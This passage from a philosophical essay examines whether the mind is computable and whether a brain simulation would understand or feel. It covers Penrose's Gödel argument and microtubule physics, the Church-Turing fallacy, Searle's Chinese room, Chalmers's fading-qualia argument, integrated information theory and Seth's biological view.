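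Such a machine could, for example, assert of every whole-number equation that it has no solution, search for solutions to all of them, and withdraw an assertion whenever it finds one. The assertions it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. No program that is unable to withdraw assertions could list all the true ones without also listing some false ones. This helps to answer Penrose's question of how mathematicians could strive towards an uncomputable ideal if they were computable themselves. A program can approach such an ideal by correcting its mistakes, although it may never be able to determine whether it has made the last correction.

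Savelyev applies the new theorems to the set of statements about arithmetic that humanity would assert in the long run and never withdraw, assuming that this set includes Peano arithmetic. It follows that uncomputable processes in the brain contribute to the set, or the set fails a fairly weak test of consistency, or it omits a true statement of arithmetic. Savelyev thinks the second possibility is implausible, because human knowledge seems to converge on the truth. If that is right and the brain is computable, there is a permanent limit on what people can find out, as Gödel's either-or conclusion also implies.

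### Penrose and Hameroff's physics

Penrose also proposes where uncomputable physics might enter the brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he thinks consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of different states such as being here and being there, but a measurement gives only one result. Penrose suggests that superpositions also collapse by themselves, because of gravity, after a time of about ħ/*E*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of matter. For a collapse after 25 ms, *E* would have to be about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules. In standard quantum mechanics the result is random,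 but Penrose proposes that in the brain it may depend on something that no program can compute.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons and other cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the warm surroundings would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. In 2002 Hameroff and two colleagues estimated that it could last up to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, or 10 to 100 ms if ordered water shields the microtubules. For a collapse to occur after 25 ms, the superposition would have to last that long, which only the estimate with shielding allows.

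Experiments have tested parts of the proposal. In the simplest model of gravitational collapse, collapsing particles give off faint radiation. In 2021 physicists reported that a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had not found this radiation. The result rules out that model but not versions without such radiation.

In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The neuroscientist Michael Wiest, one of the researchers, argued in a 2025 article that this and other experiments support the idea that consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules. The rat experiment is evidence that microtubules affect how this anaesthetic works, but the drug could have delayed unconsciousness through ordinary chemistry.

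Even clear evidence of long-lasting superpositions in neurons wouldn't show that the mind is uncomputable, since a program can compute the probabilities of standard quantum mechanics. Penrose needs evidence that collapses in the brain have uncomputable results, and none of these experiments looked for that. His main reason for expecting uncomputable results is still the argument from Gödel's theorem.

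## What computability implies for computational theories of mind

If Penrose is wrong and all three premises of the simulation argument are true, then some program reproduces everything the woman in the restaurant says and does. Computationalists would welcome this, but they also claim that her brain itself carries out computations, and that these computations explain how she reads a menu or remembers a promise.

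### The Church-Turing fallacy

Copeland (1998), in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, coined the name "Church-Turing fallacy" for the belief that the Church-Turing thesis, or some theorem of Church's or Turing's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Anyone who believes this wrongly takes the thesis to settle question (a), whether a program can compute the brain's behaviour. Piccinini also uses the name for the mistake of concluding from the thesis that computations explain the mind, which is question (d).

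Copeland's counterexample to Searle's inference from "precise steps" to "computable" is the O-machine, which Turing described in his 1938 doctoral thesis. An O-machine is a Turing machine with an extra basic operation, performed by a component called an oracle. The oracle might take the number of a program and an input, and return 1 if the program halts on that input and 0 if it doesn't. With this oracle, the machine still follows a finite program one exact step at a time, but no Turing machine can simulate it, because that would solve the halting problem. A process can therefore consist of precisely described steps without being Turing-computable. Nobody knows how to build such an oracle, and the example is no evidence that brains contain one.

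Piccinini finds an early case of the fallacy in a 1951 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised neurons that are either on or off. Such networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can if they are given a tape. Von Neumann concluded that a suitable finite network could realise anything that can be "completely and unambiguously put into words".

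If putting a behaviour into words means giving a step-by-step method for computing it, the conclusion follows, but only because this definition assumes that the behaviour is computable. The conclusion is false if any exact description will do, because "Print 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't" is a complete description, and no finite network behaves that way for every program.

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard computer with enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input–output function". Copeland and Piccinini both cite the halting problem as a counterexample. The function that pairs each program with the correct answer to whether it halts is systematic, yet no computer can compute it. The Churchlands could reply that by "rule-governed" they meant "governed by computable rules", but their claim would then leave open whether brains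 follow such rules.

### A thesis that is also true of stomachs

A computationalist could appeal to physics instead of the Church-Turing thesis, as the simulation argument does. Piccinini thinks this doesn't help much. The modest physical thesis can't show that brains compute, because it applies only to systems that compute. The bold thesis would imply that what brains do is Turing-computable, but Piccinini calls this a Pyrrhic victory, because the same would be true of stomachs and the weather. Computationalists wanted to explain mental capacities by something that distinguishes them from processes like digestion and the weather.

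Conservation of energy is similar. It holds for every organ in the body, but it doesn't explain why the heart pumps blood and the kidneys filter it.

The success of computer models in neuroscience is weak evidence for computationalism for the same reason. As Piccinini points out, scientists use computers to approximate solutions to equations they can't solve with a formula. They do this for galaxies as well as neurons. To find out whether computations explain mental capacities, we have to investigate how the brain's mechanisms work.

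Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition. Harnad accepts the thesis but thinks it means only that computers can model nearly any causal system, and notes that physicists never needed a computational foundation to study planetary motion. Chalmers's answer is that computation is what makes a system think, but is not what makes a stomach digest. This answer works only if a computer running the right program would think.

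### Dennett's ban on hidden agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried another route in 1978, starting from what a good psychological theory has to be like. In outline, the argument is:

1. A theory shouldn't explain intelligence by appealing to an intelligent part that it leaves unexplained.
2. So it must divide the mind into parts, and those into simpler parts, until the simplest tasks require no intelligence.
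3. Tasks that require no intelligence are ones that "any fool can do", like the steps of Turing's clerk.
4. By the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do anything such a clerk can do.
5. So an adequate psychology will be computable.

Suppose a theory attributed the woman's recognition of her waiter to a part of her brain that compares his face with stored pictures and picks the right one. That part would itself have to recognise faces. Philosophers call such a part a homunculus, or little man. A better theory would replace it with parts that respond only to edges or differences in brightness, and explain how their combined activity amounts to recognition.

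Piccinini accepts the ban on homunculi and, for theories that explain behaviour by procedures, Dennett's conclusion. A psychologist who claimed that people follow a procedure no Turing machine can follow, and couldn't explain how they do it, would leave intelligence unexplained. But not every mechanism works by following a procedure. A heart valve closes when blood pushes against it, without intelligence or instructions. The psychologist Fred Attneave had already stated the ban in 1961 without mentioning procedures.

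Another weakness of the third step is that a process can be unintelligent and still uncomputable, like the wave that Pour-El and Richards described. If neurons had parts like that, a theory could include them without hiding an intelligent agent. Physics and the noise in brains give us good reasons to doubt that neurons have such parts, but Dennett's ban does not.

The philosopher Judson Webb argued more directly in 1980 that people satisfy the conditions for being Turing machines. Among other things, he held that a person has only finitely many internal states and can distinguish only finitely many states of the surroundings. Piccinini replies that Turing defended such limits only for someone calculating by rote. The theorems about noise are a better reason to accept similar limits for brains in general. But even with those limits, we would have only a finite description of what a person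 does, which isn't yet an explanation.

### What the rival theories need

Computability is compatible with several very different theories of what happens when the woman remembers on Friday that she promised her friend a lift.

| Theory | What explains her remembering | What would count against it, even if her behaviour is computable |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Exact rules operate on symbols that stand for things such as the promise and the friend | The rules turn out to be only approximate, or the brain has no such symbols |
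| Connectionist | Simple units act on one another by exact rules, and the memory is a pattern across many units | The network turns out merely to carry out exact rules over symbols |
| Dynamical | Many quantities change together, without any computation | The brain turns out to store and process symbols in separate steps |
| Neural computation as its own kind | Groups of neurons transform trains of spikes according to their rate and timing | The spikes turn out to work like digits |

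Classical theories make the strongest demands because they require exact rules for items that have meanings, so the mental level must be formalisable, or nearly so. A classical theorist can blame some lapses on the machinery, as we blame a calculator's wrong answer on a low battery. But a simulation of the brain's physics provides no support for the rules these theories require, because its own rules describe ions rather than items with meanings.

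A connectionist model needs exact rules only for its units, which need not represent anything. Rules at the mental level, such as a rule about promises, could then be only approximate, as Smolensky held. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus's criticisms were largely about programs that operate on explicit representations, so they do not apply to this kind of computation.

Chalmers suspects that all the stronger versions of computationalism are false, including the claims that thinking consists of following rules and that it operates on symbols. He defends "minimal computationalism", the view that some computation, possibly as detailed as the interactions of single neurons, captures the causal organisation responsible for the mind. This view could be false if uncomputable physics affected thinking, if thinking depended on infinitely precise quantities, or if a non-physical mind worked in an uncomputable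 way. Nearly the same possibilities could make the simulation argument fail. For Chalmers, evidence that the brain is computable therefore supports a kind of computationalism that leaves open which computations the brain performs.

The dynamical view describes cognition mathematically, but not as computation. Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, defends the slogan that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an empirical alternative to the view that they are computers. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to a rule, often a differential equation.

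Van Gelder's best-known example, from 1995, is the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If the arms have length *l* and the spindle turns at ω radians per second, their angle θ from the vertical obeys

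d²θ/d*t*² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *r* measures friction. Arms half a metre long settle at about 38° when ω is 5 and about 57° when ω is 6.

An engineer could regulate a steam engine with a computer that measured the engine's speed, compared it with the desired speed, calculated a correction and adjusted the valve. Watt's governor has no such separate steps. The engine's speed affects the angle of the governor's arms while the angle affects the speed. Van Gelder thinks cognition may be more like the governor than like a calculation.

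A computer can easily solve the governor's equation, so someone who holds this view can accept the whole simulation argument and still deny that computation explains the mind. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, also argued that cognition consists of changes of state in certain non-computational dynamical systems. Chalmers would call many such theories computational, because he allows computation to be continuous and thinks a program with discrete steps could explain the same things, though more clumsily. This dispute is partly about the word "computation", but whether the brain measures, stores and calculates in separate steps is an empirical question.

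Piccinini has since come to think that brains do compute, though not as laptops do. *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* argues for asking which kind of computation the brain performs, not only whether it computes. A laptop processes strings of digits. A neuron produces separate spikes, but the intervals between them can vary continuously. Suppose one neuron fires at 10, 20 and 80 ms, and another at 10, 50 and 80 ms. They fire equally often, but the difference in timing may matter to the cells that receive the spikes. Time isn't already divided into slots that each hold a 0 or a 1.

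In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini therefore treats neural computation as a distinct kind of computation, with rules that depend on features of neural signals such as their frequency and timing. Other materials could in principle carry signals with the same features. A digital computer could still simulate neural computation to a chosen accuracy, as it can simulate Watt's governor.

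In a preprint about the limits of the Church-Turing thesis, Petters and Jung (2024) argue that computability is too narrow a standard for comparing theories of cognition. A Turing machine receives its whole input at the start and works undisturbed until it stops, whereas in a conversation each remark depends on the previous reply. Petters and Jung claim that a theory of cognition needs to include interaction, timing and several processes running at once, which the standard definition of computability leaves out. They don't claim that these features would let a brain compute uncomputable functions. A program can hold a conversation by calculating each remark from everything it has received so far, so their point doesn't weaken the argument that a computer could simulate the brain. But it suggests that two programs could give the same outputs and not be equally good explanations of how a person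 manages a conversation.

### Whether a wall runs WordStar

All these theories assume there is a fact about what a brain computes. Searle denied this in 1990. A computer's circuits contain voltages, and someone has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. He argued that computation is therefore something we assign to objects, unlike photosynthesis, which happens in leaves regardless of what anyone thinks. On the usual definition of computation, he claimed, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If he is right, we can't explain anything about the brain by saying that it computes.

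Chalmers replies that Searle's definition is too loose. Suppose a lamp switches on or off each time someone presses a button. If a person presses the button every second, the lamp goes on, off, on. We can label three successive states of a wall "on", "off" and "on", but the wall still doesn't work like the lamp. If the person had skipped the second press, the lamp would have stayed on, and nothing about the wall matches that.

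Chalmers holds that a system implements a computation only if it would reliably make the right transition from every state it could be in, including states that never occur. If the computation's state has 1,000 parts with ten possible values each, the system must meet this condition for 10<sup>1000</sup> states. A computer can do so, and so can a brain if its parts interact in the right pattern, but a wall doesn't. Searle thought that stricter definitions like this might stop walls from running WordStar, but that someone would still have to assign the computational roles. That worry seems weaker when the conditions are about what the parts would do, since they would do it whether or not anyone had labelled them.

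### Searle's room and the water pipes

Now suppose a computer simulates the woman's brain in full detail. Question (c), whether the simulation would have a mind, has two parts: whether it would understand the waiter's remarks, and whether it would feel anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone could think a program creates understanding without consciousness.

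In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to hand back, recognising them only by their shapes. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying, and one question might be whether he ate it. The rulebook is so good that the answers look like a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer running these rules as a program would do, but he understands none of the Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

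A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the notes he makes, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In another reply, which bears directly on the simulation argument, the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. Searle responded by imagining the man operating a huge set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to the rules, and the right answers come out. Searle found it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thought the system copied the pattern of the neurons' firing but not what matters about the brain, its power to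 produce thoughts with content.

Searle accepted that an artificial nervous system with the same causal powers as a brain would have thoughts, and that it might even use different chemistry. But he pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no reason to think that a simulation of understanding would actually understand anything.

Our intuitions about the room may be unreliable because of its scale. If one second of brain activity takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations, as Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for spiking neurons, a man performing one operation a second would need about 32 billion years to simulate that second, more than twice the age of the universe. It is hard to know what such a system would understand, and the man's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about it. These are reasons to doubt Searle's intuition, but showing that the system understands requires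 a positive argument, which Chalmers offers.

### The argument from organisation

Chalmers agrees that a program, as a text, has no thoughts. But a running computer is a physical object in which circuits act on one another, as neurons do in a brain. Whether a simulation has the property it simulates depends on the property. A hurricane has to contain moving air, so a computer can only simulate one. Other properties depend only on the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. Chalmers calls these organisational invariants and argues that most mental properties are among them.

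For beliefs, learning and memory, he relies on the view that these states are defined by what they do. The woman's belief that the fish is fresh is the state that was caused by what the waiter told her and that, together with her hunger, leads her to order it. A system with the same organisation would have a state with the same role. Some beliefs also depend on the surroundings, so the system would need the right relation to real fish too. Searle would reject this account, since he thinks a state could play the role and still not be about anything.

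Conscious experience is harder, because it isn't obvious that feeling something consists in playing a role. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues by gradual replacement. "Qualia" are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks. In outline:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with the same organisation as a person's brain could have no experience at all.
2. Replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to the same inputs with the same outputs. Her organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout.
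3. Her experience must then either vanish suddenly at some point or fade gradually.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron can abolish a whole field of experience, which would be unlike anything else in nature.
5. If it fades, at some stage she sees only a dull pink where she used to see bright red, but sincerely insists that the red is vivid. She is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything she is experiencing.
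6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so her experience probably stays as it was.

A second version concerns what an experience is like rather than whether there is any. Suppose that a silicon copy would see blue where the person sees red. Somewhere along the series of replacements, changing no more than a tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference to the colour. Suppose also that a switch lets either the neurons or the chips control that part of the person's brain. Each flip would change the colour she sees, but she would never notice, because her behaviour and dispositions would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

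Searle described how it might feel to have your neurons replaced with chips. Doctors hold up a red object, and you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice saying that you see red. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the brain for this horrified thought to occur. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, and Searle presumably doesn't think that the chips are producing the horror.

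Harnad objects that the argument's conclusion only repeats its premise. If the chips preserve every output, the patient will never report a change, whether or not her feelings have disappeared. This is a strong objection to treating her report as evidence. Chalmers predicts that someone who underwent the experiment would report no change and become even more convinced, but the set-up guarantees that report. His argument therefore has to rest on how implausible it is that a rational person could be so badly wrong about her own experience, and he presents it as an argument from plausibility, not a proof.

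Harnad also thinks that Chalmers confuses mirroring a causal structure with having it. The equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*² describes a circle but isn't round, and a simulated heart pumps no blood, though an artificial one can. Harnad argues that we don't make this mistake about hearts because we can see that the simulated one isn't pumping, whereas only the thinker can observe her own feelings. Feeling might depend on some physical process, as heating a house does. Chalmers accepts that some properties depend on more than causal organisation, so the disagreement is about whether feeling is one of them. The replacement argument is the main reason for thinking that feeling depends only on organisation.

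### From a silicon brain to a program

Even if the replacement argument works, it applies to a brain full of chips, each of which does one neuron's job and acts directly on its neighbours. An ordinary computer instead stores a number for each neuron's voltage, and a few processors read the numbers, update them and write them back. Chalmers tries to get from one to the other by more small steps. He imagines a tiny demon in place of each neuron. Two neighbouring demons then merge into one that does both jobs and keeps written records, and the merging continues until a single demon does everything, rather like Searle in the room. If the records still affect one another in the original pattern, through the demon, Chalmers thinks the experience survives and belongs to the whole system rather than to the demon.

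Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, implies the opposite about ordinary computers. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts together constrain the system's own past and future states more than they would separately. The quantity Φ (phi) measures this. Two units that directly control each other's next state form a small whole of this kind. If a computer simulates them, two memory cells hold their states, but neither cell acts directly on the other. The processor updates both cells, and its wiring is the same whatever it simulates.

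In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues applied the theory to a network of four simple units and to a basic computer programmed to simulate it. The computer reproduced everything the network did, but by the theory's measure it was not conscious in the same way. The researchers argue that this result doesn't depend on what the computer simulates. By their argument, a computer could simulate every neuron in the woman's brain without sharing her experience. A chip with physical connections like a brain's could have a high Φ, so the theory doesn't favour biology. It is consistent with Chalmers's view of some silicon brains, but not with his view of programs.

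The theory remains highly controversial. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests of its predictions about activity in human brains, and the results supported some and challenged others. The experiments didn't test what the theory implies about computers, which would be difficult to do. Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that for any network with feedback, some network without feedback gives the same outputs over a limited time. Under the theory, the first can be conscious but the second has a Φ of zero, so no difference in their behaviour could show that the theory is right.

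### Seth and the living brain

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a view closer to Searle's. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on our being living organisms. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on many machines. In a brain, activity continually changes the cells that produce it, and what the brain does can't be clearly separated from its physical makeup. Seth also thinks that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating its internal state, and that this links experience to metabolism. If he is right, adding more detail to a simulation of the woman's brain would make it more accurate but no more conscious.

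Seth also doubts that anyone could carry out the replacement in Chalmers's argument. Some neurons may fire partly to clear their own metabolic waste, so a chip that replaced one perfectly might need a metabolism too. Chalmers had already considered the objection that silicon couldn't do a neuron's job. He replied that no silicon system would then have the same organisation, so his principle would not apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with every conscious system having neurons and similar cells, if the laws of nature prevent other materials from having the right organisation.

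This reply protects the principle but makes it less useful to someone who wants to show that a simulation would be conscious. However, a chip only has to copy a neuron's effects on other cells. If the woman's neuron fires to clear waste, a chip could produce the same spike at the same moment with no waste to clear. To block the argument, Seth needs to show either that no chip could do this or that the metabolism itself contributes to experience. His evidence makes the link between life and consciousness worth investigating, but every undisputed case of consciousness so far is in a living thing, so it is hard to tell which features of life matter.

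Others have taken positions between Seth's and Chalmers's. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block asks whether consciousness depends on the computations that neurons perform or on the electrochemical mechanisms that carry them out, and regards the question as unresolved. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) propose a "biological computationalism", in which the brain computes, but in a way that mixes discrete and continuous processes and can't be separated from its physical material. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) that none of the standard arguments for or against conscious AI does much to settle the question.

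Asking the simulated woman whether she can taste the fish wouldn't settle whether she does. If the simulation argument succeeds, she will describe the taste as the real woman might and insist just as firmly that she can taste it. Searle, Tononi and Seth can all accept that prediction, so her answer would not be evidence against any of them.
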